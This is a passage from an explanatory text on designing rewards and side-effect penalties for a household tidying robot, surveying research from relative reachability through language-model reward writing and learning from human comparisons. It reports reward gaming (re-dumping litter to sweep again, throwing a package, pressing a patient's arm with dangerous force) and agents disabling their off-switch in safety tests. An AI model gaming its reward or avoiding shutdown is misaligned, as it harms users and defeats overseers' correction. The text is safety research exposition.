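A better baseline also doesn't fix how the penalty counts changes. If a broken vase counts as one change, breaking it carries the same penalty as sweeping up one piece of litter. That penalty can be at most 1 point, because if β were above 1, the penalty for clearing all ten pieces would exceed the 10-point reward for doing so.

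### Measuring what the robot can no longer do

Sweeping up litter seems less serious than breaking a vase, partly because someone could put the litter back. One possible penalty is therefore based on how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so once the vase is broken, smashing the mug adds no further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed relative reachability, which counts the states that an action puts out of reach:

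d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x of the room. R(s, x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the simplest version, for a room without chance events, R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can reach x from s and 0 if it can't.

Breaking the vase rules out half of the room's 5,346 possible states, so d is 0.5. The penalty for other actions depends on whether the robot can tip the bin out:

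| Action | Robot can tip the bin out | Robot cannot tip the bin out |
|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sweep up all ten pieces | 0 | 0.91 |
| Put the phone on the shelf | 0 | 0 |
| Put the ticket stub in the bin | 0 | 0.67 |

If the robot can tip out the bin, the measure correctly distinguishes breaking the vase from clearing up the litter, but it does not protect the stub, because the robot could still get it out of the bin. If the designer removes tipping to prevent the re-dumping loop, the measure penalises cleaning the floor more than breaking the vase. The floor can hold from 0 to 10 pieces of litter, which gives eleven possible states, and a robot that has swept up every piece can no longer reach ten of them.

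The 0.91 figure also depends on how the designer describes the room. If the state recorded only whether the floor was clear, sweeping it would rule out half the states instead of ten elevenths. Amodei and colleagues raised a similar concern about a spinning fan, which might count as constant or as always changing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback.

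They tested the penalties on small grids. The results below are for relative reachability in a version where states that take longer to reach count for less:

| Test | Starting state as baseline | Doing nothing throughout | Skipping the last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the diner's sushi alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid pushing a box into a corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

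An agent without any penalty did well on the first two tests, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, so the penalties caused the failures in those rows. The agent needed a penalty to behave well only in the box test.

Setting β was also easier in these tests than it would be in a home. For each penalty and each grid, the researchers tried eight values and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent. The designer of a household robot has no such score. The exact method also compares every pair of states. The example room has about 28.6 million pairs, and a real bedroom has far too many states to count.

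### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of auxiliary rewards that have nothing to do with its task. The robot learns how well it could do on each one, then pays a penalty for actions that change those prospects. In a slightly later form, the formula is

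adjusted reward = R(s, a) − (β/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

There are n auxiliary rewards, and Qᵢ is the Q-value under the i-th of them, as in Q-learning.

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 points once: for putting flowers in the vase, for putting the phone on the shelf and for having ten pieces of litter on the floor. Breaking the vase lowers the value of the first reward from 10 to 0, an average change of 3.3 across the three. Sweeping up the first piece of litter delays the third reward by the one step it takes to tip the bin out. With a discount factor of 0.95, that lowers its value from 10 to 9.5, an average change of 0.17. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore about twenty times the penalty for sweeping up the litter.

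This approach assumes that an action that ruins many unrelated goals will usually ruin the intended one too. Turner and colleagues tested it with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards on five small grids. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt and interfering with a pallet on its way to someone. With a perfect model of the grid, it passed all five tests. On one grid, as few as five random rewards were enough. Relative reachability, which they ran with a baseline of doing nothing throughout, failed the off-switch and vase tests.

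Much of the difference came from the baseline and from how each method treats gains. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it does not penalize an agent for avoiding shutdown, since the agent can do more when switched on. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalized gains.

Penalizing a tidying robot for becoming able to do more can discourage useful work. Moving a pile of boxes away from a cupboard makes everything inside easier to reach, so the robot can do more than before and receives a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues likewise warn that penalizing all differences can interfere with desirable changes.

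Amodei and colleagues had considered penalizing the robot's influence more directly, for instance to discourage it from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing metric, empowerment, measures how precisely an agent can control its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or not press it. A robot penalized for empowerment could also destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

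### Tests in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Nearby green patterns are fragile and do not affect its reward. After each attempt, a program compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent.

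Agents trained only on the reward caused a lot of damage. Their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training as they learned to focus on the task. After that, the agents became more efficient but no safer, so training a robot to tidy better isn't enough by itself to make it more careful.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried penalizing every cell that differed from its starting state. When the penalty was weighted heavily, the agents tended to do nothing. In levels with spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, agents trained with the penalty would destroy a spawner rather than let new patterns appear. Similarly, a home robot might lock up the toys so that the children can't leave them on the floor.

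A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The single auxiliary reward was the output of a neural network that compressed images of the grid into one number. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained without a penalty, and the last column compares the starting-state penalty with attainable utility preservation.

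| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty | Starting-state penalty, compared with their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
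| Build patterns among spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The method had its clearest advantage in the task with spawners, where the surroundings change by themselves, as in a home with people in it. When nothing but the agent moved, the crude penalty often protected the green cells better, but the agent got less done.

Surprisingly, a single arbitrary reward worked. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying things makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. They couldn't explain why using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse. Side effects also tended to increase when they trained agents on a wider variety of levels, which is closer to what a robot would face in different homes.

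The results also depended on β. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually during training, and when the final value was too high, the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the weight while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. It also lets the designer replace the Q-values with any scoring function. A robot's owner would no longer have to guess β in advance, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a violation.

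### Reading preferences from the room

All these penalties apply to good changes as well as bad ones. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a robot asked for coffee, which might go out and buy a cup of coffee because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker. They would rather the robot work out which changes people would dislike, and they argue that the room contains evidence about this. If a vase is intact in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

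Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers what a resident would have done before the robot arrived under different possible preferences θ. It looks for the preferences that make the room, as the robot found it, most likely:

P(room | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

The sum covers every past that could have led to this room. The algorithm assumes that the resident usually, but not always, chose actions that served those preferences.

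A simplified calculation shows how this protects the vase. Suppose a resident has walked past it 20 times. A resident who didn't care about the vase would have had a 10% chance of knocking it over each time, and one who did would never break it. The vase would then have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of still standing if the resident didn't care about it. If the robot starts out thinking both kinds of resident are equally likely, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that this one cares to about 89%.

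For a vase in a far corner, the chance of an accident might be only 1% per walk. The vase would then survive 82% of the time even if nobody cared about it, so the same calculation gives just a 55% chance that the resident cares. Shah and Krasheninnikov found this weakness in one of their test grids. When the vase was far from the resident's likely routes, the robot could infer little from finding it intact.

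The algorithm can also infer tasks worth doing. A basket of apples beside a tree suggests that the resident wants apples picked, since they didn't get into the basket by themselves. Dust on a vase is weak evidence of whether the resident wants the dust there, because it settles regardless.

Shah and Krasheninnikov developed the method for small grids where the robot knew how its surroundings worked and the reward was a weighted sum of features someone had chosen. They say the hardest part of extending it will be dealing with unknown surroundings, because a robot can't simulate the past without knowing how the world works. Krakovna and colleagues expect a robot using the method to interfere with people when the room changes, because the method takes the starting state as its guide.

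### Why tidying is a hard case

A robot can carry a box across a room and leave nearly everything else alone, but a tidying robot has to change the room to do its job. Clearing the example floor changes ten things and breaking the vase changes one, so a penalty on the number of changes mostly discourages cleaning.

The designer can leave changes the task requires out of the penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley did this for the goal cells, which was easy because the game marks them. In a bedroom, the designer would have to specify which objects are litter, and the ticket stub would be as hard to classify as before. Exempting stubs leaves the 5 keepsakes in every 100 unprotected, but without the exemption the penalty also applies when the robot throws away the 95 worthless ones.

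Reversibility is an unreliable guide to what matters when tidying a room. Suppose someone has spread papers across the floor in the order of an argument they are writing. A robot that stacks them could physically put every sheet back, so the simplest form of relative reachability does not penalize it. But the owner may not remember the order, and the robot may not have recorded it.

Inferring preferences from the state of the room creates a more direct conflict, because the robot is there to change that state. Shah and Krasheninnikov acknowledge that if the resident has a messy room, the inferred reward won't favour cleanliness, even if the designer's written reward does. Ideally, they would have the robot ask the resident about such conflicts, but in their experiments they added the two rewards together, with a weight to set the balance. With a high weight on the written reward, the robot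 clears away the papers along with the litter, and with a low one it leaves both on the floor.

The effort behind a mess could help to separate things someone wants left alone from litter. Papers laid out in order and a half-built Lego car both took effort, which suggests that someone wanted them that way. Litter gathers without effort, but so do ticket stubs that someone may want to keep. A stub pinned to a noticeboard took some effort to put there, but one on the floor gives no such clue.

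A penalty on irreversible actions would at least favour putting the stub on the shelf rather than in the bin, provided the robot takes into account that someone will eventually empty the bin. But it would also favour putting the candy wrapper on the shelf. If the penalty is large enough to save every stub, the robot will clear the floor by filling the shelf with rubbish.

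## Testing and revising a hand-written reward

The reward for the example room now has several parts, and each part needs a weight. A designer might write it as

reward = −w₁ × litter on the floor − w₂ × objects broken − w₃ × other changes to the room

The theory so far doesn't give values for w₁, w₂ and w₃. Designers usually guess them, train a robot, watch it work, adjust the weights and train again. If the robot breaks the vase, the designer raises w₂. If the next robot leaves a ring of litter around the vase, the designer lowers w₂ a little or raises w₁, and repeats the process until the robot does well enough.

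In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers to see how researchers had designed rewards for self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Eight research teams described their design process, and all eight had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers gave the full problem, meaning the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an attempt.

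Trial and error can produce reward weights that work only in the rooms where the designer tested the robot, or only with the learning algorithm and amount of training used in those tests. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a reward. If so, the final robot has more time to find a loophole in the reward than the robots the designer tested.

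They accept tuning in two cases. The first is when the designer adjusts a shaping reward, such as a potential function, that is kept separate from the reward for the task itself. The second is when watching the robot changes the designer's understanding of the task. For example, an owner who sees the robot put the mug in a cupboard may realise that it belongs by the armchair, and the designer should then change the reward. Raising the weight on litter because training is slow doesn't qualify.

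### Checks to make before training

Knox and colleagues list eight "sanity checks" for a reward function, most of which a designer can run without training anything. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Problem | How it could appear in the example room |
|---|---|
| Shaping that can change the best policy | One point for every piece swept |
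| Wrong order of preference | A clear floor and a broken vase score higher than an untouched room |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | The robot gains by cleaning even if it breaks the vase half the time |
| A loophole that training can find | Tipping out the bin and sweeping again |
| A missing outcome | No term for the ticket stub |
| The same outcome counted twice | One penalty for breaking things and another for the cost of replacing them |
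| Tuning by trial and error | Weights chosen because one algorithm learned quickly with them |
| An incomplete description of the problem | No stated time limit or discount factor |

To check that the reward ranks outcomes as the owner would, suppose there are ten pieces of litter and the robot has 100 steps. It loses 1 point per step for each piece on the floor, and 50 points for breaking the vase. That penalty is large enough to make the robot take a one-step detour around the vase. Now suppose the robot can't reach the litter without breaking the vase. Cleaning the floor and breaking the vase gives a return of −95, while waiting gives −1,000. Most owners would prefer the litter to a broken vase, so the reward ranks these outcomes in the wrong order. A penalty above 955 points corrects this.

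The check on risk is stricter. If the robot breaks the vase with probability q and the penalty is v, cleaning gives an average return of −45 − qv. This equals the return for waiting when

q = 955 / v

A penalty of 2,000 puts the outcomes in the right order, but the robot still scores better on average by cleaning than by waiting if its chance of breaking the vase is below about 48%. An owner who would accept one broken vase in 1,000 cleanings needs a penalty of 955,000. With a time limit of 200 steps, waiting loses 2,000 points instead of 1,000, and the required penalty rises to 1,955,000. The designer therefore has to set the time limit before choosing the penalty.

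The published driving rewards did badly on both checks. Knox and colleagues could calculate returns for nine of them. Seven gave a higher return for driving halfway to the destination and crashing than for staying parked. By the researchers' rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

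A huge penalty could teach an unskilled robot to stand still. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a small penalty, then raising it to its proper value as the robot improves. They also suggest starting from a policy that is already fairly good.

Loopholes are easier to find once a trained robot has done something odd. The designer takes a rollout, a recording of one complete attempt, edits it as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, and scores both versions with the reward function. If the original scores higher, the reward is probably at fault. For example, with one point per sweep, a rollout in which the robot keeps tipping out the bin and sweeping up again scores 91, while the edited version scores 10. If the edited version scores higher, the reward may be fine and the robot may need more training.

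### How experts do by hand

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. The researchers then watched 30 experts from four American research universities, including 17 PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a small game.

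In the game, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random, can't eat while thirsty, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The experts chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from a simple reward of 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the experts added rewards or penalties for other things, such as thirst.

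Booth and colleagues called a reward valid if its best policy did as well as the best policy for the simple answer. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the experts' rewards were valid. Only 47% remained valid wherever the food and water were, even though the task had just four numbers in it.

The most common cause was scoring each situation by how good it looked. In 83% of the sessions, the expert ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from worst to best and gave them numbers in that order. One expert gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, because that was better than being thirsty. The best policy for that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time.

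The same habit could affect a tidying robot. Suppose a designer gives each step a score of −1 if the room is messy, 0.3 if it is half-tidy and 1 if it is tidy. To get from half-tidy to tidy, the robot has to empty a cupboard onto the floor and repack it, which leaves the room messy for 40 steps. Over 100 steps, repacking the cupboard earns −40 + 60 = 20 points, while leaving the room half-tidy earns 30. So the robot leaves the room half-tidy, even though the designer ranked the three states correctly.

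Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 experts (68%) had overfitted their reward, tailoring it to one training set-up. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. The researchers retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by 20,000 points with any of the three. This is a low bar, equal to four extra steps without hunger per 200-step game. Some gaps were much larger. One expert abandoned a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per game with one algorithm, and submitted another that gave 0.2.

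Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a separate experiment without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with a discount factor of 0.99, then again with 0.8, and each time ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A designer who tunes a reward and later changes the discount factor may therefore have to start again. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn, and judging the agent only by the first.

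### Why careful designers still get it wrong

Part of the explanation is that designers work from examples. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who thinks of certain situations and makes sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in those. The robot then meets a situation the designer didn't consider, such as unfamiliar terrain. Similarly, a reward written with only mugs, phones and wrappers in mind may work well for those objects but fail when the room contains a half-built Lego car.

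*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) traces errors to what the designer believes about the robot. The designer chooses a reward to produce an intended outcome, but may be wrong about what the robot can do or which behaviour the reward will favour. People may also leave out outcomes they think are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. A designer who doesn't know that the arm can tip out the bin has no reason to distrust a reward of one point per sweep.

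In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has them mixed up, so every reward the designer would approve makes the agent press the wrong switch. They use this example to prove that sometimes no single reward is right both under the designer's beliefs about the task and in reality. They conclude that a robot should try to infer the outcomes the designer expected instead of looking for one true reward.

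The example depends on the agent being unable to act after it presses a switch. A reward based on states and actions can therefore score only the presses. If the designer could reward the resulting state, the same reward would work whichever switch led to it. That is another reason to reward a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning, though rewarding the result doesn't help with outcomes the designer never thought of.

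### Designing for one room at a time

When a designer tunes one reward for several rooms, a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in the kitchen can make it worse in the bedroom. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined those rewards.

Averaging the numbers wouldn't work. Suppose a designer sets the penalty for breaking a vase in three rooms:

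| Room | Points lost by going round the vase | Penalty chosen | What the robot does, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 5 | 10 | Goes round |
| Kitchen | 40 | 50 | Goes round |
| Hall | 200 | 20 | Knocks it over |

The average penalty is about 27, which would break the vase in the kitchen. Ratner and colleagues instead treat each choice as evidence about the intended reward. They assume that the designer usually picks a proxy that produces good behaviour in that room:

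P(proxy | intended reward, room) ∝ exp(β × intended return of the behaviour the proxy produces)

The number β sets how reliable the designer is assumed to be. If the designer is very reliable, the bedroom shows only that the vase is worth more than 5 points, the kitchen shows that it is worth more than 40, and the hall shows that it is worth less than 200. If all values from 40 to 200 are equally plausible, the robot plans with their average of 120, which gives the intended behaviour in all three rooms.

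Ratner and colleagues tested this by having people set reward weights with sliders, 30 of them for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move near a table, a vase and a person. Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average than designing for all of them together, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is how much less of the intended reward the robot gets than it would with the best possible behaviour.

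Further experiments on the grid, with easier and harder sets of environments, showed smaller gains. The method cut time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With all five present, the designer had to weigh them all at once anyway, and with only two, the task was easy using either method. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

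Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. Someone designing a tidying reward has to decide what the robot should do with the ticket stub. Splitting the work by room makes it easier to turn a known preference into numbers, but Ratner and colleagues left for later work the case where the designer hasn't yet settled on a preference.

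The choice of test rooms matters too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that picks the next environment for the designer to examine. With simulated designers, it led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the ones that looked most difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars. For the tidying robot, a bare room with one vase and one ticket stub might reveal more than a cluttered one.

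### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

People find it hard to give a rollout a score, but can often say which of two is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such comparisons to grade a reward function before anyone trains a robot on it. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

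P is the number of pairs of rollouts that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose the owner of the example room ranks four rollouts from best to worst, in the order of the columns below. The reward gives one point for each piece off the floor at the end, with different penalties for breaking the vase.

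| Vase penalty | Clears ten, vase intact | Clears nine, vase intact | Waits | Clears ten, breaks vase | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 1 |

A score of 0.67 here means that five of the six pairs are in the right order. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so the designer also has to look at which pairs are wrong. In this case, it is the pair in which the robot should leave the litter alone to save the vase. Even a score of 1 would not guarantee that the reward is right, since none of these four rollouts includes a ticket stub.

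Muslimani and colleagues recommend comparing rollouts that differ widely, such as those from robots partly trained on different rewards. In the hungry-and-thirsty game, scores from 12 rollouts closely matched scores from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that adding a potential-based shaping reward leaves the coefficient unchanged if the rollouts start the same way and the task never ends.

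They asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for that game. Participants picked the one that produced better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight weights from scratch for a simulated moon lander. Landers from the six who saw the coefficient after every change touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it.

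With groups this small, one person can change the average a lot. The second group's average and standard error were both 0.20, which is what one perfect score and four zeros would give. People who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, only slightly less than the 50 times for the others.

### Having a language model write the reward

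Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this adjusting to language models. Most such systems follow the same loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. An automatic check rejects programs that don't run.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each remaining reward.
4. The system scores each policy, usually with a measure of success that comes with the task.
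5. The system keeps the best reward and reports the results to the language model, which writes the next batch.

Eureka made this approach popular in 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes one round from a real Eureka run in which a robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained on them had success rates from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the language model figures on how the value of each part, such as the parts for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then used those figures to revise the function.

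Eureka's feedback is numerical, so two very different failures can look the same. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package, standing behind it, keeping contact with it and pushing it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package instead. The package reached the target, so the success rate didn't reveal the problem.

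Reward Design Agent splits the instruction into subtasks and uses a vision-language model to score each subtask from recordings of the robot. In an early round, a humanoid robot pushed a box by leaning its torso on it. The model detected that the hands were barely touching the box and rewrote the subtask to require contact with both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so pushing with one hand or none earned no reward for moving the box.

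The robot was already getting the package to its target in every test after the first rounds. Its score for following the instruction kept rising, from 0.30 to 0.68. Across four whole-body tasks, the results were:

| Reward | Followed the instruction | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people for the benchmark | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |

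On twelve simpler tabletop tasks, the two automated systems were much closer to each other, and both beat the human-written rewards. The first column shows how well each robot followed its instruction, which Lee and colleagues had another language model judge rather than people.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests many of these ideas under equal conditions. Its benchmark, BIRD, breaks 14 published methods into separate design choices that researchers can switch on and off. The study compared six of the methods, and most were hard to tell apart. It then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

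- judging each policy as it was when it scored highest on its own reward, instead of at the end of training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking the rewards by success at the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation

Feedback between rounds helped Eureka on only three of ten tasks. The experimenters gave it a budget of 16 reward functions and had it write them either all at once or in several rounds with feedback in between. On the other seven tasks, this choice made little difference. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights on the terms summed in the reward, much as human designers do.

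Ranking by task success is also the hardest choice to transfer to tidying. A simulator can check whether a button has been pressed, but someone has to define a test for a tidy bedroom before success can be measured there.

### Judging the result

The BIRD study also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two people watched 257 clips of trained robots, without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated how fully the robot had completed its task. On simple manipulation, such as opening drawers and pushing objects, their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78. On assistive tasks, such as feeding a patient or scratching an itch, the correlation was 0.36.

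One scratching policy scored well on the reward supplied with the task, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, had a similar problem. Nine of the 67 clips for those tasks earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. The researchers then wrote simple programs that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

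Both raters co-wrote the study, and the figure of 0.36 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.76. The weak correlation also doesn't always count against the benchmark. On the assistive tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because an arm held in a plausible position looks successful from a distance, and the camera often couldn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. Video also doesn't show how much force is applied, even when it is 3 kilonewtons. Using a vision-language model as the judge doesn't remove that difficulty.

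With automation, people no longer have to write and adjust formulas by hand. A typical search in the BIRD study trained 40 policies without anyone choosing a weight, whereas the moon-lander participants made more than 40 adjustments by hand. But people still had to describe the task, choose the score and check that it measured what they thought it did. In the BIRD study, human inspectors found inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome. If the language model is told only to "tidy the room", it may write well-written code that bins every ticket stub, and a score based on litter will rank that code highly.

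### A checklist for a tidying reward

1. Write down the result the owner wants, the time limit, the discount factor and what ends an attempt. Keep any bonuses that only speed up learning in a separate formula.
2. Before training, calculate the return for a good clean-up, for waiting, and for every trick you can think of, such as tipping out the bin, covering the camera or hiding litter under the rug.
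3. Ask the owner what risk of breaking the vase would be acceptable, and work out the penalty from that.
4. Have the owner rank about a dozen varied rollouts, including some with ticket stubs and half-finished projects. Look at every pair that the reward puts in the wrong order.
5. Train in several rooms, including nearly empty ones, and with more than one learning algorithm.
6. Watch the robot, and also record what a camera can't show, such as how hard it grips and what is in the bin.
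7. When it misbehaves, edit the mistake out of the rollout and compare the two returns before changing any weights.
8. After each change, repeat the earlier checks, then test the robot in rooms that you didn't use for tuning.

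## Learning the reward from people

The example room's owner ranked four rollouts only to check a formula that someone else had written. With enough such rankings, a program can fit the reward function directly to them. The owner can pick the tidier of two rooms even if they can't define what makes a room tidy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear how to write a suitable reward from a robot's sensor readings. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it.

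If people can demonstrate the task, the robot could copy them, as Tau plans to do with its pilots' recordings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that researchers often prefer to learn a reward when the robot has to outperform people or work in new surroundings. For example, a reward for keeping the vase intact still applies in a room with a different layout, where a copied movement is little use.

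### Learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward under which it makes sense. A basic version has four steps:

1. Record a person tidying the room several times.
2. Guess a reward, for instance by choosing a weight for litter on the floor and another for a broken vase.
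3. Work out which behaviour would score best under that reward.
4. Compare this with what the person did, adjust the weights so that the person's behaviour scores better against the alternatives, and return to step 3.

In early papers from 2000 and 2004, Ng and Russell, and then Abbeel and Ng, looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. Armstrong and Mindermann report that researchers have mostly replaced this with a method that allows for mistakes. It assumes that people are more likely to do things that score well:

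P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β × return)

Ratner and colleagues used the same rule to model how designers choose a proxy reward. The number β again sets how reliably the designer picks the better option.

Take the vase that stands between the robot and the last five pieces of litter. Going round it gives a return of −50, and knocking it over gives −45 minus whatever penalty v the person has in mind. If those are the only two options, the chance that the person goes round is

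P(goes round) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v − 5)))

Suppose the person goes round 19 times out of 20. With β = 1, the best-fitting penalty is 5 + ln 19, or about 7.9. With β = 0.1, which describes someone much less attentive to differences in return, it is about 34. The same recordings therefore give different penalties depending on how careful the designer assumes the person was. If the person goes round all 20 times, a larger v always fits better, so the program needs an extra rule to keep the penalty finite.

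Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task in a way that suits the robot. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person only has to watch the robot's attempts and choose the better one.

### Learning from comparisons

To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of two recordings, the model gives the chance that a person prefers A as

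P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Rearranging this gives the difference in reward:

R_A − R_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose people compare tidied rooms A and B ten times and choose A eight times. The estimated difference in reward is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If they also choose B over C nine times out of ten, that difference is ln 9, or about 2.20. Adding the two puts A ahead of C by ln 36, or about 3.58, so the model predicts that people would choose A over C about 97% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

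The choices reveal only differences, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

A reward model needs to score situations that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network that gives each step of a recording a number, then added up the numbers. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty for poor predictions. For the ten choices between rooms A and B, the penalty is

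−8 ln P − 2 ln(1 − P)

The loss is 6.9 if the network predicts an even split and 9.3 if it gives A a 99% chance. It is lowest, at 5.0, when the network predicts 80%, the share of people who chose A. That prediction corresponds to a difference in reward of 1.39 between the rooms. If the rooms differ only in where the phone is, the whole difference must come from the phone. If room A also has less litter, the network needs other comparisons to learn how much each contributed.

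People also sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the two options, so the observed share of choices for A is 0.9P + 0.05. If people choose A eight times out of ten, P is about 0.83, and the difference in reward rises to ln 5, or about 1.61.

### The 2017 experiments

In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent practises using the current learned reward while people compare pairs of clips of its behaviour and the reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far. The agent can therefore practise for far longer than anyone could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment.

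The researchers first used tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and kept for scoring. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and compared clips lasting one or two seconds. They usually took three to five seconds to answer.

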